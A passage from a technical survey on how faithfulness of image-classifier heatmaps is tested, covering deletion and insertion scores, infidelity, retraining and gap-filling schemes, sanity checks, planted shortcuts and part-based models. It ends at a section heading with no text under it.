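Even for a simple model, which heatmap scores best can depend on what replaces the removed features. In the running example, f = 3a + b + 2c with a = 1, b = 5 and c = 0.5, the output is 9. The table shows the outputs after one, two and three removals in each attribution's order, first when removal sets a feature to zero and then when it lowers the feature by 0.5.

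| Order of removal | Set to zero | Average | Lowered by 0.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient times input (b, a, c) | 4, 1, 0 | 1.67 | 8.5, 7, 6 | 7.17 |
| Gradient (a, c, b) | 6, 5, 0 | 3.67 | 7.5, 6.5, 6 | 6.67 |
| Random (mean of all six orders) | 6, 3, 0 | 3 | 8, 7, 6 | 7 |

When the removed parts of the input are set to zero, gradient times input scores best and the gradient scores worse than a random order. With the smaller change, the two methods' positions are reversed, and both rankings are correct.

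The feature removed first is missing from every altered input, the second from all but one, and so on, so the best order starts with the features whose removal lowers the output most. Setting a feature to zero lowers the output by the feature's gradient times its input value, while subtracting the same amount from each removed feature lowers the output in proportion to that feature's gradient.

Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2024), in *Back to the Baseline*, prove this for linear models in general. If the replacement is zero, gradient times input, integrated gradients, occlusion and RISE get the best deletion scores. (RISE, the heatmap method that Petsiuk and colleagues introduced with their scores, covers the photograph with many random masks and averages the masks, giving more weight to those that leave the probability high.) If the replacement adds random noise to the feature, the gradient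 and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input, get the best scores. The same methods are best at insertion. However, the published proof for noise has a sign error. It adds noise that averages +0.5, which raises the output when the weights are positive and makes the gradient order the worst. The result holds if the noise lowers the features, as in the table.

Picard and colleagues compared more than 15 heatmap methods on a ResNet50, using over 2,000 photographs. They replaced pixels with constant colours, noise, local averages, shuffled pixels or versions of the image that kept only some of its frequencies. The methods' deletion ranking changed greatly from one replacement to another. It was just as unstable on a vision transformer, a newer kind of network that processes an image as a set of patches. A researcher could therefore look for a replacement that favoured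 their preferred method.

On the ResNet50, the insertion ranking was much more stable across 11 replacements and 14,000 heatmaps. Picard and colleagues measured how unusual each altered image was for the network by its distance from the nearest known image in the network's internal representation. On average, 80 percent of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, while most of the deletion score came from the early steps, when the photograph was largely intact. They conclude that insertion mainly favours maps that quickly turn a blank image into an image the network can handle. If so, the rankings agree because every version of the test shares this bias, so their agreement is not evidence that they are right.

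Picard and colleagues found that the ranking of 12 methods still depended on which of 10 replacements they used, even when they subtracted the deletion score from the insertion score, which might seem to balance the two problems.

### Infidelity

Deletion ignores the size of the attributions. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, test the numbers themselves. They subtract a random change I from the input, use the attributions to predict how far the output S will drop, and compare the prediction with the actual drop:

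infidelity = average over I of (Σᵢ IᵢRᵢ − [S(x) − S(x − I)])²

An infidelity of 0 is perfect. The flat function from earlier, 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, shows how much the score depends on the choice of I. The gradient is 0, so it predicts no drop. If the tester lowers x by 0.5, the output stays at 1 and the infidelity is 0. Lowering x by 2 instead reduces the output by 1, so the infidelity is 1. Integrated gradients, expressed per unit of x, gives ½. It correctly predicts the drop of 1 for the large change, but wrongly predicts a drop of 0.25 for the small one.

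Yeh and colleagues work out which explanation has the lowest infidelity for several kinds of change to the input. Some of these explanations must be multiplied by the size of the change to give the usual attributions.

| Change to the input | Best explanation |
|---|---|
| A tiny change to one feature | Gradient |
| One feature set to zero | Occlusion |
| All features moved to a fixed baseline | Any complete method, such as integrated gradients |
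| Random groups of features set to zero, with suitable probabilities | Shapley value |

An infidelity score is meaningful only together with the kind of change made to the input, and the choice of change largely determines which explanation scores best. That is acceptable if the choice follows from what the user wants to know. An engineer who worries about small sensor errors should test small changes, and one who wants to know whether the classifier needs a watermark should remove the whole watermark. For photographs, Yeh and colleagues suggest removing squares, because removing scattered pixels hides very little when their neighbours are still visible.

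### Retraining the classifier or filling the gaps

Sara Hooker and colleagues proposed a different solution in 2018, called ROAR (remove and retrain). If a classifier has never seen photographs with black holes, its errors on them prove little. ROAR therefore makes the holes familiar:

1. Compute a heatmap for every photograph in the training and test data.
2. Replace the top pixels, for example the top 30 percent, with a fixed colour in all of them.
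3. Train a new classifier from scratch on the altered training data.
4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test data. A large fall means that the removed pixels held information that the new classifier could not find elsewhere.

Several heatmap methods did hardly better than random rankings in this test, as Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026), in *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, recount.

But ROAR no longer tests the classifier that the heatmaps explain, because it trains a new one. Suppose two features carry the same information and the original classifier uses only one. A faithful heatmap highlights that feature, ROAR removes it, and the new classifier learns to use the other. Accuracy doesn't fall, so the faithful heatmap scores badly. ROAR measures whether the removed features held information that the rest of the input lacks, but a faithful heatmap has to show which features the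 original classifier used.

The shape of the holes can also reveal the class. If a heatmap traces the outline of a bird, removing those pixels leaves a black, bird-shaped hole, and the new classifier can learn to recognise the shape. ROAD (remove and debias), which Yao Rong and colleagues proposed in 2022, makes the holes harder to detect by replacing each removed pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise. It tests the original classifier without retraining, which also saves a great deal of computing.

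Filling gaps from the surroundings has the opposite weakness to black pixels. Hsieh, Fang and Wei (2026) warn in *AIM* that the filled area can still contain information about the category. Picard and colleagues give the example of a classifier that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A program that repaints missing areas realistically will replace the snow with more snow. When it later removes the dog, it paints snow there too, which adds evidence for "husky". A heatmap that correctly highlighted the snow would then get a poor deletion score.

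### Looking for a better replacement

A good replacement should remove information without making the image unusual. None of the existing replacements that Picard and colleagues tested did both, and those that removed more information generally made the images more unusual. With most of them, the network made a confident prediction even for an image that consisted only of the replacement. A grey square that looks empty to a person may therefore still affect a network's prediction.

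They therefore derive the blank replacement from the network itself. A program searches for an image that brings all activity in the network's second-to-last layer to zero while keeping the mix of coarse and fine detail typical of the training data. The last layer's output then depends only on its own constants. The resulting images look like abstract textures and differ from one network to the next. On the ResNet50, this replacement removed more information than the others while staying closer to the training data.

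This helps but doesn't remove the problem. The image produces zero activity only as a whole, but deletion pastes parts of it into a photograph, where they can create new edges and shapes. The problem in the linear example also remains, because a tester still has to choose how far to move each feature. Picard and colleagues add that the search may not find the best image.

Adversarial information masking (AIM) takes its replacement pixels from an attack on the classifier. The attack changes the whole photograph slightly, in ten steps, in whatever direction increases the classifier's error. Hsieh and colleagues set the size of the attack so that accuracy on fully altered inputs drops to about chance. They then copy pixels from the altered photograph into the original, either in the heatmap's order or in reverse, and measure the gap between the two accuracy curves. A useful heatmap should produce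 a large gap, and a random one none.

The comparison with random maps checks the test itself. Across images, sound recordings and brain signals, AIM generally gave random maps a gap closer to zero than black pixels or a version of ROAD did. Hsieh and colleagues also checked whether the two removal orders ranked the heatmap methods alike. AIM's rankings agreed best in 30 of 48 settings, but for images it led the version of ROAD by only five settings to four.

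Yet for all six kinds of data, the method that scored best with AIM was not the best with either of the other two replacements. For images, SmoothGrad-CAM++, a variant of Grad-CAM, scored best with AIM, while plain Grad-CAM scored best with the other two. For sound spectrograms, the methods that scored best with the other two were among the worst with AIM.

The running example suggests why. If the attack may change each feature by at most 0.5, it lowers a, b and c by 0.5 each, because all three weights are positive. This is the smaller change in the table, for which the gradient order wins. So for a linear model, AIM measures sensitivity to small, targeted changes and isn't a neutral test. Deep networks are less simple, and for images the plain gradient came last under AIM. The altered pixels also don't hide anything from a person, so the test measures how easily the classifier can be misled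 at those places, which may differ from how much it normally relies on them.

Poolpol and colleagues removed parts of an image more cleanly. They compared seven heatmap methods on 116 test scans, using a vision transformer that sorts breast MRI scans into "no lesion", "benign" and "malignant". Because a transformer handles patches separately, a program can leave a patch out of the computation instead of painting over it. HiResCAM, one of the methods, is a variant of Grad-CAM that skips the averaging of derivatives. Here are the deletion scores for removing patches in a random order and for two of the methods.

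| Replacement | Random order | Grad-CAM | HiResCAM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 0.355 | 0.347 | 0.358 |
| White | 0.409 | 0.332 | 0.383 |
| Darkest value in the scan | 0.476 | 0.323 | 0.388 |
| Patch left out | 0.512 | 0.336 | 0.417 |

With black patches, all methods did about as well as a random order, and HiResCAM did slightly worse. With patches left out, Grad-CAM did much better than the random order. Someone who tested only with black patches would have concluded that the heatmaps were worthless. Poolpol and colleagues attribute the result with black patches to out-of-distribution images, since their "black" was ten standard deviations below the average brightness and darker than anything in the test scans. That can't be the whole explanation, because their "white" was equally extreme and still showed differences between the methods.

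They conclude that rankings depend strongly on what replaces the removed parts of the input. But Grad-CAM and a method called Gradient Attention Rollout had the two best scores with all four replacements. Only the order of these two changed, and the differences between them were well within the margin of error. A result that holds across several replacements is more credible than any single score. The classifier was right only 57 percent of the time. A heatmap can still be faithful to a poor model, but the ranking might differ for a better one.

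### Heatmaps trained on the test

If deletion and insertion measure faithfulness, the obvious next step is to search for the heatmap with the best scores. Two teams did this in 2026 by training a second network that looks at a photograph and produces a heatmap for a fixed classifier. Sorting pixels gives no useful gradient for training because the order changes in jumps, so both teams replaced the sorting with a smooth approximation.

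In *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026) trained their network, Ra-NEM, on 10,000 photographs. Each training step kept a random number of the top-ranked pixels, replaced the rest with black, blur or noise, and adjusted the network to keep the classifier's probability high. They then tested it on 1,000 other photographs using insertion minus deletion, a score where higher is better, with blur for insertion and black for deletion.

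| Method | ResNet50 | VGG-16 | ConvNeXt | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.568 | 0.532 | 0.253 | 0.336 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.397 | 0.313 | 0.332 | 0.456 |
| Gradient | 0.396 | 0.296 | 0.158 | 0.325 |
| Ra-NEM | 0.607 | 0.395 | 0.468 | 0.506 |

Of nine methods, Ra-NEM scored best on three classifiers but came fifth on VGG-16. The ranking of the older methods also changed with the classifier. RISE scored best on VGG-16, but integrated gradients beat it on the vision transformer and on ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional network.

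A high score means something slightly different for Ra-NEM than for Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM's formula does not come from the deletion test, so a good result is some independent evidence that the formula captures what the classifier uses. Ra-NEM is trained on the test, so its good result shows first of all that the training worked. The score still accurately measures how the probability changes when pixels are removed in the order the explanation ranks them. But if the test has a flaw, training will tend to produce explanations that score well because of it.

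Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, describe one such flaw, in which a network trained to rank individual pixels could learn fine patterns that exploit weaknesses of the classifier, like the invisible changes that produced "airliner", instead of finding the evidence for the category. To prevent this, they ranked larger squares during training, varied the size and position of the grid, and penalised isolated bright spots. Ra-NEM ranks single pixels and uses no such penalty.

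Their method can also adjust a heatmap further on the photograph being tested. On a vision transformer, three adjustment steps improved the average deletion score from 0.138 to 0.122 and the insertion score from 0.611 to 0.649. An existing method called TIS still did better on a measure that the training didn't target, which dims each pixel according to its attribution and counts how often the classifier becomes more confident. Confidence rose for 45.6 percent of photographs with TIS and 42.3 percent with the adjusted maps. On a related measure, the average loss of confidence, each method did better on one of two classifiers. Schinagl and colleagues acknowledge that deletion and insertion are only proxies for the quality of an explanation.

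Møller and colleagues have good evidence that Ra-NEM didn't merely learn the peculiarities of black pixels and blur. They trained one version for ConvNeXt with noise alone, and it scored 0.465 in the usual test, almost the same as the 0.468 of the version trained with noise, black and blur. Ra-NEM also stayed ahead of RISE and integrated gradients when they scored all three methods with only one of these replacements at a time. So its advantage carries over to replacements that it didn't train on. These experiments can't rule out that it exploits weaknesses that show up under every replacement.

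The other rankings in the same comparison can change with the replacement used for the removed parts. On ConvNeXt, integrated gradients beat RISE by 0.332 to 0.253 when deletion used black and insertion used blur. RISE won when deletion and insertion used the same replacement, whether noise, black or blur.

Training on the curves also exposes an assumption behind every ranking of pixels, which Møller and colleagues call monotonicity: the best set of ten pixels must be contained in the best set of eleven. Suppose feature c alone gives an output of 1, while features a and b give 2 together but are useless separately. The best single feature is c, but the best pair is a and b, so no single ranking can give both. Møller and colleagues grant that the assumption is unrealistic for many models, but point out that anyone who shows a single heatmap makes it implicitly.

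### Why this class and not that one

Deletion tracks the probability of one category, but people often want to know why the classifier preferred one answer to another. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (Elisha, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an image classified as a sports car rather than a convertible. Wheels are evidence for both, so a heatmap that highlights them can score well on deletion without explaining the choice.

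For this kind of question they use contrastive heatmaps, which show what favours one class over another. Let A be the predicted class, "sports car", and B the most probable alternative of the same kind, "convertible". The tester takes the heatmap of what favours B over A, blacks out its top 10 percent, then 20 percent and so on up to 90, and computes

contrastive score = average of [p(A) − p(B)] over these steps

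If the heatmap is right, removing the parts of the image it marks as evidence for "convertible" should leave "sports car" well ahead. But "sports car" is the predicted class, so it is already ahead before the tester removes anything. The tester therefore needs to compare the heatmap's score with a random map's.

Three other scores are for questions about groups of classes. The score for "why a sports car and not another car?" averages the fall in the probability of "sports car" and the mean rise among the other cars. If "sports car" falls from 0.8 to 0.3 and the others rise by 0.08 on average, that step contributes (0.5 + 0.08)/2 = 0.29. The score for "why a car?" is the average fall across all cars, and the score for "why a car and not a truck?" combines the fall among cars with the rise among trucks.

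Elisha and colleagues compared methods on four classifiers and three collections of photographs. Iterated integrated attributions, which extends integrated gradients to the inner layers of the network, came first throughout. For the sports-car type of question on a ResNet50, it scored 25.1, against 22.6 for Grad-CAM and 13.5 for integrated gradients. Some of the researchers had developed the winning method. When an older contrastive measure placed it third, Elisha and colleagues took this as a sign that the measure was faulty. That is weak evidence, because they judged the measure by whether the method they expected to win came first.

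The new scores fill a gap by checking whether a heatmap answers the user's question. When Poolpol and colleagues averaged Grad-CAM's maps over all three diagnoses, so that the map no longer answered a question about any one of them, its deletion score worsened from 0.336 to 0.475, close to the 0.512 of a random order. But the contrastive scores still require choosing what replaces the removed parts of the image. Elisha and colleagues normally used black pixels, and report that blur, noise and other replacements gave similar trends.

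### What a good score supports

A method's published scores are averages over a thousand or more photographs, often for a different classifier from the one being explained, so a particular heatmap can still be unfaithful when the scores are excellent. Møller and colleagues show photographs on which Ra-NEM did much worse than other methods, despite its high average. A high published score is a reason to try a method, but anyone who wants to rely on a particular heatmap should run the deletion test on that photograph and classifier.

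The curve should be compared with the effect of covering other parts of the photograph with a patch of the same size and shape. Removing single pixels in random order is too easy a baseline to beat, because scattered holes hide less than one solid patch of the same area. If covering the face lowers the probability of "husky" much more than covering other places, and this holds whether the patch is filled with black, blur or the neighbouring pixels, the engineer can say that this classifier's answer for this photograph depends more on what is in that area than on the other areas tested.

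The engineer can't conclude that the classifier recognised a face, since the curve would look the same if the classifier had responded to the texture of the fur or to a collar. The test also doesn't show that a pixel twice as bright is twice as important, because it used only the order of the pixels. It doesn't predict the effect of a small change, such as slightly darker fur. Finding out whether high-scoring heatmaps help people understand a classifier better takes separate experiments with people.

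Zhang, Figueroa and Hermanns (2025), in *Saliency Maps Give a False Sense of Explanability to Image Classifiers*, go further and argue from their own experiments that the existing scores don't compare heatmaps fairly or meaningfully. This criticism is too harsh when a comparison on one classifier gives the same result with several replacements for the removed pixels. Even then, the comparison shows only that one heatmap orders the pixels better than another, and both may miss what the classifier relies on. To find out whether a heatmap is right, researchers need a classifier whose workings they already know.

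## Tests on models that were altered or whose workings were known

A network stores what it has learned in its weights. After replacing them with random numbers, a tester knows that the network can no longer tell a cat from a dog, so a heatmap that reflects the network's learning has to change. Adebayo and colleagues built two tests on this idea in 2018 and called them sanity checks.

### Random weights and shuffled labels

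In the first test, the tester computes a heatmap, replaces the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers, and computes the heatmap again. The tester then randomises the next layer down too, and so on until the whole network is random. A variant randomises one layer at a time and leaves the others intact. Adebayo and colleagues ran this test on Inception v3, a widely used photograph classifier, and on smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and pictures of clothing.

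In the second test, the tester shuffles the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 may be labelled 7, and trains a network until it gets more than 95 percent of the training images right. The network can only do this by memorising them, and it does no better than guessing on new images. If a heatmap reflects how images relate to their labels, it should differ between this network and one trained on the correct labels.

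| Method | Random weights | Shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Map changes | Map changes substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Map changes | Map breaks up into separate pieces |
| Guided backpropagation | Almost no change | Some change, but most of the digit stays highlighted |
| Integrated gradients, gradient times input | Signs change, outline stays | Signs change, outline stays |

Adebayo and colleagues concluded that the gradient and Grad-CAM pass their tests, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM maps together, fail. Guided backpropagation's failure fits the proof that it largely redraws the photograph. Grad-CAM's pass is less clear-cut, because on Inception v3 its maps fell in the same high-scoring group as those of the two failing methods on structural similarity, a measure that compares the local patterns of two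 images and equals 1 if they are identical.

Integrated gradients and gradient times input gave the most deceptive result. With several blocks of layers randomised, a viewer could still make out the bird in the photograph. The ranking of pixels by the size of their attributions also stayed similar. But when the ranking took the signs into account, its correlation with the original fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. A made-up example with three pixels shows how this can happen:

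| Pixel value | Trained gradient | Product | Random gradient | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 1 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 6 | −0.5 | −5 |

The two gradients are unrelated, yet in both products the third pixel is by far the largest and the first is zero. The photograph determines the sizes of the values and the network mainly contributes their signs, so software that draws only the sizes hides most of what the network contributed.

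Even the plain gradient can trace outlines without any learning. Adebayo and colleagues showed this for a network with one 3-by-3 filter, a ReLU and a sum. The gradient at a pixel is the sum of the filter weights at the neighbouring positions where the ReLU was active. In a uniform area of the image, every position has the same activity, so the gradient is constant. At an edge, the activity changes, and so does the gradient. This happens even with a random filter, which helps explain why some heatmaps look so much like the output of an edge detector.

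*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) repeated the weight test on VGG-16 with more methods. DeconvNet, PatternNet and PatternAttribution all failed. The last two extend the idea behind Pattern to deep networks. So a method that works on a two-feature linear model, as Pattern does when it ignores the suppressor, may have a deep version that doesn't reflect a network's upper layers.

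They also computed gradient maps of clothing pictures for two networks, one trained on clothing and the other only on handwritten digits. The structural similarity between the maps was 0.70, which they count as moderate, but the correlation between the pixel rankings was 0.001. A viewer would see roughly the same shirt in both maps, even though the second network was not trained on clothing.

### The objection that the task decides the outcome

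A method can fail the weight test even if both of its heatmaps are right. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, point out that in a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing a network can respond to, so a good method may highlight it for both the trained and the random network. Many photographs in the standard collections also show a single centred object. In their analysis, the task influences both what the trained network learns and which images the tester looks at, so similar maps may be due to the task rather than the method.

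They therefore designed tasks in which a trained network should respond to a different part of the image than a random one:

- In the first task, half of the digits lacked their lower half, and the network had to tell whole digits from cut ones.
- In the second, some pictures contained a rectangle or a circle next to the digit. One network learned to name the digit and another to name the added shape.
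- In the third, each image showed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only the first kind of object determined the label.

Guided backpropagation now produced clearly different maps for trained and random networks. In the third task, it highlighted only the espresso for the trained network but both objects for a random one. The plain gradient did equally well, so the test was no reason to prefer either method.

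This finding shows that guided backpropagation doesn't always ignore a network's weights. It is consistent with the proof because the proof assumes random weights, while a trained network may stop passing on signals from objects it has learned to ignore. But the evidence is mainly example images that the researchers judged by eye, and it doesn't overturn the original result for ordinary photographs. An engineer looking at a guided backpropagation map of a single centred dog still can't tell whether the network has learned anything about dogs.

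In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) conclude that the outcome of the weight test depends more on the model than on the method. They applied the test to three networks that find objects in an image and draw boxes around them. They scored the maps by eye on 15 images, using criteria such as whether a fully random network still produced something like an edge drawing. With guided backpropagation, the detector EfficientDet-D0 scored 7 and Faster R-CNN scored 1. With integrated gradients, the scores were 7 and 5.

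Guided backpropagation had an unfair advantage on EfficientDet-D0 because that network has no ReLU units, so the method has nothing to modify and computes the gradient. The automatic measure was also flawed, because random weights in Faster R-CNN produced a checkerboard pattern that raised the structural similarity of maps that highlighted different places.

Passing either test shows only that the map depends in some way on the network's weights or the labels. A program that used the weights as the seed for a picture of random noise would pass both, because any new weights would give a new picture. A failure is more informative, but only about similar networks and images. An engineer cannot use a map that fails to detect a bug that has reset the upper layers, because the map would look the same with or without the bug.

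### Planting a shortcut

A stricter test uses a network for which researchers already know the correct heatmap. They can create one by planting a shortcut, a cue that predicts the label in the training data but has nothing to do with the task. In the 2020 study, Adebayo and colleagues pasted every bird in the training images onto a sky and every dog onto a bamboo forest. The trained network then labeled empty skies "bird" and empty bamboo forests "dog" with 97 percent accuracy, which showed that it had learned the backgrounds.

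One test compared the heatmaps of 15 methods with two reference maps. The first map put all the importance on the background and none on the animal. Structural similarity to this map was between 0.44 and 0.70 for 13 methods, but below 0.08 for two variants of SmoothGrad. The second map weighted the background by the method's own heatmap of the same background without an animal. Every method scored at least 0.78 against this map, and the two SmoothGrad variants scored 0.89 and 0.98.

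The second comparison is too easy to be good evidence that the methods reveal the shortcut, although Adebayo and colleagues read both results that way. A method that only traces outlines would trace the same bamboo stems with or without a dog in front of them, so it would score well for any network. Guided backpropagation and DeconvNet scored 0.82 and 0.83.

The same study tested whether heatmaps can expose wrong labels in the training data. The researchers flipped 10 percent of the labels and compared the heatmap of a mislabelled image with the heatmap a network trained on the correct label gave for the same image. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99, so looking at the maps would not reveal the error. The maps may still be faithful, because one wrong label among many may hardly change what the network computes.

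In another experiment, 54 people saw a dog classifier's predictions and heatmaps and rated how ready the classifier was for sale on a scale from 1 to 5. With gradient maps, the median rating was 4 for a sound classifier and 2 for one that relied on the images' backgrounds. With integrated gradients, it was 3 for both. People rejected other defective classifiers more firmly, but mostly because they could see that the predicted breeds were wrong.

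### When nobody knows what to look for

The sky and bamboo tests don't show whether explanations can reveal a cue nobody suspects, because the researchers knew where to look. In practice, an engineer may receive a network that relies on such a cue. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) simulated this with hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. On the hand X-rays, the network had to estimate the stage of bone growth, and the researchers pasted a hospital's tag onto every image of a child before puberty. In other versions, the cue was a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

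To make sure that a network used the tag, they took X-rays that it had not assigned to the pre-puberty group, added the tag, and counted how often it changed its answer to that group. They called a network faulty, or in their term "spurious", if this happened in more than 85 percent of cases. A sound network had to stay below 10 percent for every cue and class. They then compared heatmaps by structural similarity. These are the averages for the tag on hand X-rays:

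| Heatmaps compared | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty network, tagged image, against a map of the tag alone | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Sound network, tagged image, against the same map of the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Faulty against sound network, both on untagged images | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.75 |

The heatmaps highlight the tag for the faulty network (first row), but they also highlight it, only somewhat less, for a network that doesn't use it (second row). On the dog photographs, the gradient even highlighted the tag less for the faulty network (0.71) than for the sound one (0.76). An engineer who sees the tag highlighted therefore can't conclude that the network uses it. For the blurred background, all methods did poorly even when the researchers knew what to look for.

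The third row represents an engineer who has only untagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that nothing in these heatmaps would reveal the fault. The results for guided backpropagation support this directly, because the two networks' maps are very similar. The other methods' maps differ a good deal, so for them the conclusion assumes that the differences don't point to a tag. Two sound networks might differ just as much. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues that some explanations may be effective for unknown shortcuts, and proposes a score for comparing different kinds of explanation. But the score also relies on comparing networks with and without the shortcut, which an engineer who has one network and doesn't suspect a shortcut can't do.

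The 2022 study tested two other kinds of explanation, TCAV and influence functions. TCAV measures how much a class depends on a concept, such as "hospital tag", that the user defines with examples. Influence functions rank the training images by their effect on a prediction. TCAV detected the tag and the stripes with fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, but only if the user thought to test for them.

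To see how people interpret such explanations, Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use. About half of the participants had trained a model before. Only some participants knew that the classifier might rely on a shortcut. The table gives the median answers on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely).

| Explanation | Sound, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, warning |
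|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influence functions | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who were given both the warning and TCAV rejected the faulty classifier. Explanations made people less willing to recommend it (their rating fell from 4 to 3 without a warning), but influence functions lowered the rating of the sound classifier just as much.

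Adebayo and colleagues advise engineers who suspect that a network relies on a visible cue, such as a tag, to compute heatmaps for the associated class on images that contain the cue. But these engineers can test their suspicion without heatmaps by adding the cue to images and running the network again, as the researchers did to establish which networks were faulty.

### Artificial birds with removable parts

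A planted shortcut gives researchers one thing to look for. *FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) instead measures the importance of every part of an object, using 50,500 computer-drawn images of 50 invented bird species. Each species has a unique combination of beak, eyes, feet, wings and tail. The program can redraw any image without one of these parts, and the resulting drop in the network's score for the species is taken as the part's correct importance.

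Removing a part of the bird measures that part's importance, as occlusion does, but without putting a grey square in the image. The training images already include birds with missing parts, labelled with every species that still fits, so a bird without a beak is not an unusual input for the network. Hesse and colleagues add up a heatmap's attributions within each part and compare the totals with the measured importances.

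They also use the fact that they know which parts suffice to identify a species. If a network is almost always right, it must rely on at least one sufficient set. The score for an image is the best overlap between the parts P that the explanation marks as important and any sufficient set Pᵢ:

score = maxᵢ |P ∩ Pᵢ| / |Pᵢ|

For example, if only one species has both a particular beak and a particular tail, those two parts are enough to identify it. A heatmap that marks the beak and the wings includes one of the two, so its overlap with that set is ½. Five further tests check, among other things, whether removing the marked parts changes the model's answer and whether heatmaps for different species highlight different parts.

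Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that removing one part at a time assumes that the parts contribute independently. If a network needs the beak or the tail but not both, both get an importance of zero. So even here the "correct" answer for single parts is an approximation. A method that does well on cartoon birds also may not do well on X-rays.

Models with planted cues can also be used to check other tests of faithfulness. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) proposed a set of trend-based tests and applied them to a network with a planted background. Both the tests and similarity to the known answer ranked a smoothed and squared version of integrated gradients above the original. The same kind of check would make scores based on removing pixels more credible.

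### Asking about a different class

Some failures are visible without a planted cue. Identical heatmaps for "tiger shark" and "great white shark", for example, can't explain why a network chose one over the other. In *CASE*, Williamson, Ji and Dwyer (2025) computed heatmaps for a network's two most probable classes and measured what share of the top 5 percent of pixels the two had in common. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below 50 percent. The team sampled 1,000 photographs per network and kept those that the network classified correctly.

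Grad-CAM passed for only one of four convolutional networks, DenseNet. All four were trained on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 categories. Of Grad-CAM's variants, Ablation-CAM also passed for one network, LayerCAM for two, and Grad-CAM++ and Score-CAM for three. But when Williamson and colleagues used a later layer of DenseNet, where nearly all feature maps were active instead of fewer than 20, Grad-CAM and three of the variants failed for DenseNet as well.

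Their own method, CASE, passed for all four networks. It removes from Grad-CAM's gradient whatever the class shares with the three classes that the network most often confuses with it. If g is the gradient for the class and h the average gradient for the other three, the method uses

g − (g · h / h · h) h

Suppose two feature maps have g = (3, 1) and h = (1, 1). Then g · h is 4 and h · h is 2, so the method subtracts (4/2)h = (2, 2) from g and keeps (1, −1). The second feature map supported the class, though no more than it supported rival classes, and it now counts against the class.

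CASE's success on this test is partly built in, because the method subtracts the very overlap that the test penalises. A separate check is therefore more informative. Covering the top 5 percent of CASE's pixels lowered the network's confidence about as much as with the other methods on DenseNet and ResNet. On VGG, LayerCAM lowered it by 0.154 and CASE by 0.132. (Williamson and colleagues also list Grad-CAM++ as better than CASE on VGG, but its drop was only 0.102.)

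A high overlap isn't always a fault either, because the two most probable classes are often similar. For example, a network may use the dog's head as evidence for two breeds of terrier.

### Encoding each part alone

Some classifiers produce their own explanations. Part-based models divide an image into regions and report how much each region contributed. A wing might contribute, for example, because it looks like a typical wing of the species. These explanations may mislead even though they seem more reliable than post hoc heatmaps, because many part-based models are now vision transformers, which mix information between all patches of the image. By the time the model scores the wing, the numbers at the wing's position may contain information about the head.

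Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams (2026), in *Keeping Parts Honest*, tested this by running each region through the network without the other patches. If the explanation is right, the model should still recognise most images. The table shows some of their results, as percentages of correct answers, on photographs of 200 bird species.

| Classifier | Normal | Regions alone | Regions alone, after retraining |
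|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 82.9 | 42.6 | 54.3 |
| ProtoPFormer | 84.0 | 35.7 | 43.1 |
| ProtoViT | 82.5 | 0.7 | 15.4 |
| PDiscoFormer | 88.8 | 55.9 | 85.1 |
| SOP | 80.5 | 75.5 | 87.9 |

The middle column exaggerates the problem, because a lone wing is an unfamiliar input for a network trained on whole birds. Retraining the last layers helps to separate this effect from that of information missing from the regions. PDiscoFormer recovered almost completely, so its regions contain nearly enough information, even though the original network didn't rely on them alone. The first three models recovered much less. ProtoViT's result was partly due to the choice of regions, since it reached 44.8 percent with larger parts. SOP lost so little because it already processes groups of features separately.

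In a second measurement, Tomczyk and colleagues left the networks unaltered, painted over a part in the image, and checked how much evidence the model still assigned to it. In the part-based models other than SOP, 62 to 108 percent of the evidence remained. A model could thus assign strong evidence to a wing that had been painted over.

They then built a model, IsoPartFormer, that computes each part's contribution only from that part's patches, with separate terms for pairs of parts. It classified 91.9 percent of the birds correctly, compared with 92.6 percent for the same model when patches could exchange information freely. The contributions it computed had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the effects of removing the parts, while no other model exceeded 0.34. It also passed the test with random weights. The parts aren't completely isolated, because the model still uses the whole image to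 divide the bird into parts and weights each part by its share of the bird's area.

In a pilot study with 33 people, participants who saw IsoPartFormer's explanations picked the correct species in 43.4 percent of cases, compared with 40.4 percent for those who saw Grad-CAM's. The gain is small given how much the two methods differ in faithfulness, but the study was too small to be conclusive.

### Training a network to have plausible heatmaps

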